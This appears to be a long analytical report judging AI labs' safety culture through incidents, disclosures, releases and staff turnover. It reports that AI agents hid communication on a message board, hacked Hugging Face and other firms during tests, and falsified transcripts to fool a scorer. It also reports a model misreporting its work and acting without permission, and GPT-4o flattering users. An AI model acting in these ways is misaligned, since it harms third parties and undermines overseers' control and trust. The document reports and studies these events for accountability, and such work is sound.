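| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its role publicly |

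The entries for 27 June and 17 July come from two articles that draw on the technical report: Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

On 5 July, OpenAI already had the information to see that this was more than an outage, but the people leading the response did not. OpenAI says the message board's existence and the significance of what the agents were doing "were not apparent to the leaders responsible". The leaders dealt with the immediate fault and let testing restart. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. In Reason's terms, OpenAI lacked an informed culture on this point, because what one team had seen in May did not reach the managers who needed it in July.

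The decision on 27 June was a different kind of failure, because the on-call staff knew about the message board and judged that it didn't justify stopping the test. Better communication alone would not have changed that decision. They needed a lower threshold for stopping, or a better understanding of what agents might do when they can talk to one another.

Hindsight makes both decisions look worse. A fair assessor would ask how many odd alerts the on-call staff handled that month and how many came to nothing. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. If so, staff may have got used to them, as NASA's managers got used to foam coming off the shuttle's tank. That would explain the decision on 27 June, but it would also be a more worrying sign about the culture than one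 bad decision.

How quickly OpenAI disclosed the incident depends on which event the delay is measured from. It did so publicly two days after the alert on 19 July, 24 days after the alert on 27 June, and about eight weeks after the team's first sighting. A lab that published its "average time from detection to disclosure" could use the two-day figure without saying anything false.

The quick disclosure in July is some evidence of openness. No law required OpenAI to disclose, according to Booth. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police, so OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by staying silent.

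OpenAI's later account is fairly frank about the missed signs, although its wording varies. Axios quotes the technical report as saying that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary on OpenAI's website says they "should have", which, unlike "could have", admits that staff ought to have acted on what they knew.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

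OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. Automated alerts now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also added some of the monitoring that its internal tests had lacked.

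Under the new 30-minute rule, a severe alert stops a test unless the staff on duty find a good reason to let it continue, whereas on 27 June they let a test continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. The effect will depend on which alerts OpenAI classes as most severe. If a message board between agents counts only as a moderate problem, staff could again let the test continue.

Outsiders could judge the pause rule by how often staff use it, if OpenAI published how many severe alerts it had each quarter, how many led to a pause and how many of those pauses were unnecessary. Some unnecessary pauses would be a good sign. If the rule never stops a harmless test, probably either its threshold is too high or tired engineers are finding reasons not to apply it.

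### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. OpenAI planned one two-day visit but invited the three researchers back twice to fill gaps identified in the draft reports, for a total of six days at its offices. It also provided about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

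OpenAI also limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. They could not examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation process or its planned reforms. They could therefore explain much more about the agents' behaviour than about the company's. Nobody has published an independent account of why the sighting in late May went no further, although that question bears most directly on safety culture.

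OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

METR says in a footnote that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. The investigators stand by their findings, but this pressure is likely to be greater for findings about managers than about software.

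State officials may learn more because they can investigate without being invited. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents, Axios reports. Emails from late May and June could show who knew about the message board and what they did with the information.

### The break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google

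OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. It found signs of a problem and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. Anthropic said the two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

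That search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering transcripts to give to METR, an outside investigator. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, which came to light partly because METR was about to see the files. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported in September that the wider search had found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

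The news site The Information first reported Meta's case in early August, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems and promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts". *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) describes Meta's initial statement as very brief and vague.

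Google's models broke into three companies in May, but the public did not learn of it until the *Wall Street Journal* reported it in September. Google then confirmed the details, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accuses Google of keeping the matter quiet for months.

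| Lab | When it happened | How the public learned | First account from the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | The victim announced an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified itself on 21 July | An initial disclosure, followed in August by a technical report and METR's investigation |
| Anthropic | January to July | Anthropic's own announcements on 30 July and 9 September | A detailed account of each of the first three incidents, and later a full transcript of one |
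| Meta | By early August | A press report, which Meta confirmed | A short statement and a promise of more |
| Google | May | A press report in September, which Google confirmed | Confirmation of the newspaper's account |

OpenAI had the shortest delay between event and disclosure, about ten days from the height of the attack. Google took about four months, and Anthropic took about eight months to disclose its January incident. Anthropic did worst by this measure, but it was the only one of the four to find and announce break-ins that neither a victim nor a journalist had made public.

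The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all took place in tests built or run by the same security company, Irregular, and all followed from an error that left a supposedly closed test connected to the internet. Much of the evidence therefore comes from one contractor's mistakes, and an observer who treated the incidents as three independent signs of carelessness would overestimate how much they reveal about the labs.

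Whichever company left the connection open, each lab was still responsible for checking its contractor's work and watching what its models did. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps others manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov that she was taken aback by how long OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had taken to detect the behaviour, and that they had not been watching in real time.

### Whether the response tells more than the incident

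Because the same contractor, Irregular, was involved in similar failures at three labs, the labs' responses are easier to compare than their incident counts. Whether a model broke into a real company depended partly on luck, such as which tests Irregular had set up wrongly and whether a real business had the same name as an invented one. But the labs chose whether to search old records and publish what they found.

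A lab's response to an incident is stronger evidence about its culture if the incident would otherwise have stayed secret. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of labs with a strong culture and 20% of labs with a weak one would search their old records after a rival's disclosure and publish break-ins nobody else had noticed. The likelihood ratio is 3, so an observer who was 50% confident that the lab's culture was strong should move to 75%. If instead 95% of labs with a strong culture and 80% of those with a weak one would admit responsibility once the victim had called the police, the ratio is about 1.2, and the same observer should move only to about 54%.

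By this reasoning, Anthropic's July announcement is better evidence of openness than a confirmation that follows a newspaper report. But Anthropic also had something to gain, since OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity and Anthropic's post listed ways in which its own incidents were different. The post described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment.

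In September Anthropic largely withdrew that claim. After more thorough tests, it concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and had acted recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. Anthropic took six weeks to revise its account, compared with the six years INSAG took to revise its first account of Chernobyl. A lab that publishes quickly will often get something wrong, so its willingness to publish a less flattering correction is a better sign of its safety culture than the first post.

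Counting incidents would penalise Anthropic for searching its old transcripts. It has disclosed four break-ins, and a lab that never searched would have none to disclose. The total also depends on whether it includes incidents from other organisations' tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separately lists an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August from its own testing of Claude. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

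Responses after the fact are limited evidence too, because once an incident is public, lawyers and senior executives decide what to say, knowing that customers and regulators are reading. OpenAI's on-call decision of 27 June is better evidence of its everyday habits than the 37 pages it published in August, because the people who made the decision didn't expect anyone outside to hear of it. Outsiders learned of the decision only because an accident followed and OpenAI chose to describe it.

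The occurrence of an incident still matters when it repeats an earlier one. One break-in through a contractor may be bad luck. If the lab announces a fix and a similar break-in follows six months later, either the fix failed or nobody checked it. A repeat is evidence about what Reason called a learning culture, and it is harder to explain away than a first incident. For each incident, assessors should record what the lab promised to change and look for later incidents with the same cause.

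### What labs have to report, and who reads it

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, list four kinds of incident:

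- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls

A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the threshold for reporting is high. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Deception must be reported only if it shows a materially increased risk of that kind and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

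The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody physically. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, in an attempt to fool an automated scorer. It would be hard to argue that this falls under the last category, because it would have to meet the law's standard of catastrophic risk. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told Booth that with the bar so high, "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported".

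Even when a lab reports an incident, the public won't see the report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. If there are six critical incidents in the summary, readers won't know whether six labs had one each or one lab had all six. The law may help the state respond to emergencies, but it gives outsiders almost no information for comparing labs.

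The 15 days also start only when a lab discovers an incident, so a lab that monitors its models poorly has longer to report. If the law had covered Anthropic's January incident, the report would have been due in August or September, because nobody at the company noticed the break-in until August.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored it, said that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. He said the final version, after lobbying by OpenAI and others, does not.

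The European code of practice requires more of the companies that sign it. According to Kodama and Chen, they must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days, and their reports must include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. A proper root-cause analysis would have to cover what staff knew beforehand, which OpenAI kept outside METR's remit.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require reports of a short list of events, including loss of control and a model hiding its actions from monitoring. But as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, this requirement would apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened during tests.

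## What releases and product behaviour show

Outsiders can see when a lab launches a model, what it publishes with the launch, and how the model behaves toward users, without an accident or a reporting law. They therefore have far more of this evidence than of any other kind, but they often confuse its two types.

Release practice consists of a lab's choices, including how long it tests a model, whether it publishes the system card on launch day, whether it ever delays or cancels a launch, and whether it keeps to its own safety framework. Product behaviour is what the model does once the public has it. The lab's choices affect that behaviour, but so do technical difficulty, the number of users and luck, so a chatbot can insult its users without anybody at the lab having decided that it should.

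Release practice is usually the better evidence of a lab's priorities, but most release decisions have several possible reasons, and the lab chooses which one to announce.

### Launching without a system card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, although it had undertaken to share its test results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said publicly that xAI had tested the model for dangerous abilities. The company published a card in August, about six weeks after the launch, and does not seem to have explained the gap.

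A missing card is stronger evidence than a published one. Under the first section's invented figures, a detailed card raises an observer's confidence that a lab's culture is strong only from 50% to 60%. The same figures imply that 10% of strong labs and 40% of weak ones publish no such card, a likelihood ratio of 0.25, so a missing card should lower that confidence from 50% to 20%. Writing up tests takes little work once a lab has run them, so a lab that publishes nothing has probably either run few tests or not made the write-up a condition of launching.

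A model card published late is less valuable than one published on time, even if the text is identical. People used Grok 4 for six weeks without knowing what its developer had found. A lab that writes its card after launch also knows which faults the public has noticed, and can write with those in mind.

A system card may change even if it is published on time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published its *Safety overview* (2026) the same day. The full system card from OpenAI (2026) has a dated list of later changes. On 22 September the company noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's new results. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. The dated list is good practice, because without it only readers who had saved the first version could spot the changes. The appendix also shows why one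 card per model may not be enough, since a model working unattended all day poses different risks from the same model answering questions.

### Pledges to pause, and actual pauses

Several labs once promised to stop development if their models became too dangerous to handle safely. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, published by Axios, reports that by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such commitments. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that several of the reviewers have long been worried about advanced AI, so some readers may discount the phrase, but anyone can compare the old and new policies.

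The labs' main argument concerns competition. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. The argument alone is weak evidence for or against a good safety culture, because a careful lab could sincerely believe it and a careless lab would find it just as convenient.

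The change in wording also removes a way for outsiders to check whether a lab keeps its promise. They can see whether it stops at a set threshold, but a lab that has promised to stop only when its rivals do can carry on for years without visibly breaking its word.

A few weeks after the reviewers' criticism, OpenAI paused anyway.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Pauses activities involving Astra, its next major model |
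| 18 August | Announces a pause in some model work and a rewrite of its safety framework |
| 28 August | Restarts a large training run |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| Week of 21 September | Pauses training of its most advanced models |
| 28 September | Confirms that it has dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |

MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stated reason for the first pause was that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, which calls for extra safeguards. Its previous models had reached only "high". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, meanwhile, maintained that its existing precautions were good enough and that it had no need to slow down. Both companies had weakened their pledges,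 but only one paused, so the wording of the pledges was a poor guide to what either would do.

OpenAI seems to have used the time, introducing isolated test environments and monitoring across Astra's work as an agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI says the wider pause took substantial engineering effort and significantly delayed its research. But the pause was short. On 26 August the company said its largest planned training run remained on hold, and two days later it restarted the large run it had paused, saying the new requirements were in place. Astra came out 27 days after the first announcement.

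The September pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. The August safeguards could not have prevented this if it happened in June, but if it happened in mid-September, they either failed or did not cover the work in question.

OpenAI's rewrite of its framework is also ambiguous. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began revising the document as its models approached the thresholds. Rules written before anyone has encountered a danger are bound to be vague, and a lab should update them as it learns more. But a lab that revises a limit just as its models reach it can also remove the inconvenient parts. An outsider could judge which has happened by checking whether the new text sets stricter or looser requirements for the model that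 prompted the rewrite.

### Restricting who gets a model

A lab can limit a launch instead of cancelling it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could use it to secure their software. The company said it did this because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. That may well have been the real reason, but outsiders without access had little way to check.

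Turning away customers loses revenue, but it doesn't prove that a lab is cautious. A lab that is short of chips might also limit access, and claiming that a model is too dangerous to sell is a very effective way to advertise it. In June, Anthropic released a safer version. Dianne Penn, its head of product management, research and labs, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

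OpenAI chose a different restriction for GPT-6 Astra. Two days before the launch, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the company would release the model widely but limit access to certain abilities. This brings in more revenue than selling to a short list of customers, but the lab must rely on its filters to stop anyone who tries to get past them, instead of mainly trusting its customers.

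Either restriction would be better evidence if the lab stated in advance its conditions for lifting it. Outsiders could then tell whether the lab lifted it because it had solved the problem or because a competitor had launched something similar.

### The launch OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra days or weeks before its planned launch in October 2026, over concerns that its researchers had raised in internal tests, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was due in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

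The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better described as a cancellation than as a delay, the term Beaumont (2026) uses in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, because Zeff says that OpenAI will put its effort into the safety of later, more capable models. OpenAI also gives up less than it seems to, because much of the work on Astra can presumably go into its successors.

The decision has several features that a good safety culture would produce. Staff raised a problem, managers listened, and the company gave up a commercially attractive model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged that the model had improved on "model laziness", which customers would have noticed and liked.

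Some of the model's faults, however, such as misreporting its own work, would have driven customers away, so even a lab indifferent to danger might have held it back. In the first section's invented example, 10% of labs with a strong safety culture and 1% of labs with a weak one would cancel a nearly finished product on their testers' advice. Seeing a cancellation raised an observer's confidence that a lab's culture was strong from 50% to 91%. If 4% of weak labs would cancel a model with these faults, the ratio between the two rates falls from 10 to 2.5, and the observer's confidence rises only to 71%. The timing gave OpenAI another incentive, since the announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump in Washington, while its chief executive was publicly calling for a slowdown.

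A sceptic could also ask why OpenAI found the problem so late. GPT-6.1 Astra was planned for only a month or so after GPT-6 Astra, which left little time to deal with any problems that testing found. On the top rung of Hudson's ladder, the product team asks for tests early and allows time to act on the results.

A fault can be found late even if the earlier checks were sound, because some faults appear only when a model is nearly finished. OpenAI has described testing many adjustments to a model separately before combining them, and in one case in 2025, changes that each looked beneficial may together have caused a serious fault. An assessor would want to know whether earlier versions of GPT-6.1 Astra had shown the same tendencies, when somebody first reported them, and whether the company set the October date before or after seeing the results. Without those facts, the cancellation is good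 evidence that OpenAI's last check before launch can stop a product, but it doesn't establish much about the earlier checks.

Releases and product behaviour show little about how a lab handles models it never releases. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI also wants development inside the company to be safe, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". A model that doesn't meet that bar can still be in use internally.

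### The update that flattered its users

Judging a lab by how its products behave is harder, as two failures from 2025 show. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

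Anyone who saw only the flattery could suppose that OpenAI had not tested the update, had tested it well but missed something subtle, or had known about the fault and launched anyway. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, listed remedies such as better training techniques and more guardrails. The software developer Simon Willison criticised it as "relatively thin". Two employees publicly added technical explanations, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects. One blamed a system message with unintended effects, and the other said that the company hadn't built in enough nuance when using feedback from users. The public could not have learned from either explanation that anyone had doubts before the launch.

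The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and the company thinks the new signal weakened another one that had been limiting flattery. Willison (2025) was delighted with the account and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

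The update then did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But the company also has experienced staff talk to each new model, and some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers went with the favourable test results over this impression, which OpenAI describes as "the wrong call".

The account shows that testers spoke up and that managers heard them but gave more weight to users' approval than to expert judgement. The flattery alone could not have revealed any of this. The account does not show that the managers were reckless. The warning was vague, some testers were mainly worried about tone and style, and nobody had specifically flagged flattery. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year. If testers had found something slightly off each time, a manager could reasonably have stopped worrying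 about it.

A less excusable failure is that the launch process included no test for flattery, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems. As with the message board in 2026, people at OpenAI knew something that did not reach the point where it could have changed a decision.

The account also shows a gap in how outsiders judge releases. OpenAI said it described its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". It had expected this update to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce it. A scorecard that checked whether each new model came with a system card would not have covered this update.

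In 2025, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative. Until then, it had used deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases. In 2026, almost 17 months after the promise, it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was deceptive. Outsiders can't tell whether the promise caused this decision. But the decision is what they would expect to see if OpenAI had kept its promise, and few promises in this field get even that much confirmation.

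### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The same day, xAI said that it was removing the posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported that the company also thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it identify problems quickly. The remark suggests that xAI was relying on the public to notice what its own monitoring had missed.

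xAI gave a fuller explanation late that Friday. It apologised for the "horrific behavior" and blamed an update containing "deprecated code", which had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in other people's posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. According to the statement in The Post Millennial (2025), the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions.

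If this is accurate, a change to a system that posts publicly to millions of people went live at night, and no test caught its effect first. We can learn more about xAI from that than from the posts alone, which could have come from the training data, a deliberate instruction or a trick by users.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This change was deliberate, and xAI made it only days before the accident. The Decoder doubted the official explanation partly because Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts". The old code may have triggered the posts, but in its account xAI does not say who wanted a more provocative chatbot or whether anyone objected.

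Critics could make this comparison only because xAI publishes Grok's instructions. It promised this in May, after Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations and the company blamed an employee's unauthorised change. It also promised constant monitoring and tighter control over changes to the instructions. The July failure started with a different kind of change, but nobody at xAI stopped that change in time either. By the standard for repeated incidents, this reflects worse on xAI's culture than a single failure would.

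xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the posts and before it had published its explanation. Whatever caused Grok's behaviour, the decision to go ahead with a major launch in the middle of an unexplained failure belonged to the company.

### How much a bad product should count

Careful labs also ship faulty products, because nobody can test every conversation in advance and rare faults appear when many people use a model. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, a lab whose 500 million users each have one conversation a week will have about 500 bad conversations a week, while a lab with an equally good model and a million such users will have about one.

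Suppose a conspicuous failure like GPT-4o's has a 60% chance of happening at a careless lab in a given period and a 40% chance at a careful one. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. An observer who began with even odds should now think there is a 60% chance that the lab is careless, so the failure is only weak evidence of carelessness.

The published explanation can change the odds further, in both directions. The table continues the example with more invented figures.

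| What the observer learns | Chance if the lab is careless | Chance if it is careful | Ratio | Odds of careless to careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product failed | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 (60%) |
| Managers had set aside a warning | 50% of failures | 20% of failures | 2.5 | 3.75 to 1 (79%) |
| The lab itself disclosed the warning | 20% of such cases | 50% of such cases | 0.4 | 1.5 to 1 (60%) |

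With these figures, the credit a lab gets for disclosing the ignored warning exactly offsets the damage from having ignored it. Real figures would not balance exactly, but an observer who counts the ignored warning without considering who revealed it will judge candid labs too harshly. If a journalist had uncovered the warning instead, the third row would not apply and the observer's estimate should stay near 79%.

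For the same reason, a fault in one part of a lab is limited evidence about the others. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its reviews of general behaviour were less robust and formal than its tests for dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. Anyone who inferred from the flattery that OpenAI was equally casual about bioweapons would have been generalising from one of its weakest processes.

### Safeguards that stay with the product

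Inferring a lab's internal practice from its products assumes that the lab uses the same safeguards for both. The attack on Hugging Face gives a strong reason to doubt this. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had none of the instructions, filters or review of risky actions that protect ChatGPT customers.

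OpenAI later found, on the same kind of hacking test, that running the model with ChatGPT's standard setup could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If the model attacked infrastructure in 5% of runs without that setup, a reduction of that size would bring the rate below 0.05%. An outsider who tried the public version 1,000 times would then probably see no attacks. These trials would give the outsider an accurate view of the product but almost no information about the danger inside the lab.

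The labs deliberately removed some of the safeguards. OpenAI explained in July that it had left out the filters that block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the model's full ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that its models had also run without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. This is defensible, because a test can't measure what a model can do if a filter blocks its attempts.

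The same defence does not apply to monitoring, which need not stop a model from doing its task. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many of its main training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the tests that went wrong. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

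In August 2026 Anthropic completed a long risk report and published a redacted version, so the public evidence is less complete than the internal evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a detailed appendix on how the company monitors internal use, with a section on the limitations. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses several lapses that the company disclosed, including a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

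METR reviewed the internal version of the section on misaligned models in Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

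So even an unusually candid public document gave too favourable a picture. Anthropic may not have intended this. A lab has a good security reason to withhold the examples that most clearly show how its monitoring fails, because an attacker, or a future model trained on the text, could learn from them. A redacted account of safeguards is therefore likely to make them look better than they are, even when the lab is honest.

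Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's report, so they too relied on what the company had chosen to write down. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, which counts in its favour because the findings undercut the confidence it had expressed in August.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) required much more than public products, including the four labs' best internal models and non-public information about monitoring. Labs could let everyone make part of this comparison by publishing what share of training, testing and staff use each product safeguard also covers. OpenAI has so far described its coverage before the July attack in words such as "many" and "a significant majority". Percentages would let outsiders see whether the gap was closing, without revealing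 how any safeguard works.

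## What staff turnover shows

The people who run a lab's monitoring know how much of its work goes unmonitored. When one of them resigns, outsiders learn something about how an informed insider views the lab, and sometimes that person also explains why they left.

A safety researcher who quits also gives up a salary, unvested shares (promised but not yet handed over) and access to models that nobody outside can study as closely. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Hardly anyone would do that over a minor disagreement, so his resignation is good evidence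 that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show whether he was right about OpenAI.

### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of how people respond when they are unhappy with an organisation. They can leave it (exit), or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them put off leaving and try harder to be heard. So a loyal employee who resigns has probably tried speaking up first and decided that it wouldn't work.

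Jan Leike, who had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders before he resigned, fits this account. So does Jerry Tworek, a senior OpenAI researcher who worked on reasoning models. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* cites people close to Tworek as saying that the leadership rejected his requests for computing power and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with the chief scientist. But Tworek's dispute was about research resources, so even when someone clearly leaves after failing to persuade the leadership, the reason may have little to do with danger.

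Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. He began with Nigeria's railways, which kept performing badly despite competition from lorries for freight. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost their most demanding critics. A lab can lose its critics in the same way. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that Rosie Campbell left OpenAI in late 2024, after the company had dissolved her team, and mentioned "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture". Earlier departures had helped to cause hers, so an observer who multiplied the likelihood ratios for all of them would count some evidence twice.

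Employees' objections can carry more weight when they threaten to leave, though. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He returned within days. A single safety researcher has no such power unless many colleagues would also leave.

### Retention figures and how analysts made them

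The best-known retention figures come from a talent report by SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. The report counted how many people hired at least two years earlier were still at the company at the end of their second year. These people joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Fortune (2025) described the same figures as retention among people hired over the last two years. Companies would find it much easier to score well on that measure, because it would include people who had started the month before.

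SignalFire's 2026 report has no retention figures for individual labs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes the newest comparison of labs, by the British company Zeki Data. Zeki used public information from August 2026 on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Its main measure is the number of people a lab hires for each one who leaves.

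| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Equivalent yearly loss | Hires per leaver (Zeki) | Yearly growth since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 20% | 3 (2025) | Not given |

The third column assumes that people leave at a steady rate, so 80% retention after two years means about 89% after one, or a yearly loss of about 11%. SignalFire (2026) put the yearly loss of engineers at large technology companies at about 9%. Anthropic's well-known 80% is unremarkable compared with that figure, even allowing for new recruits usually leaving more readily than veterans.

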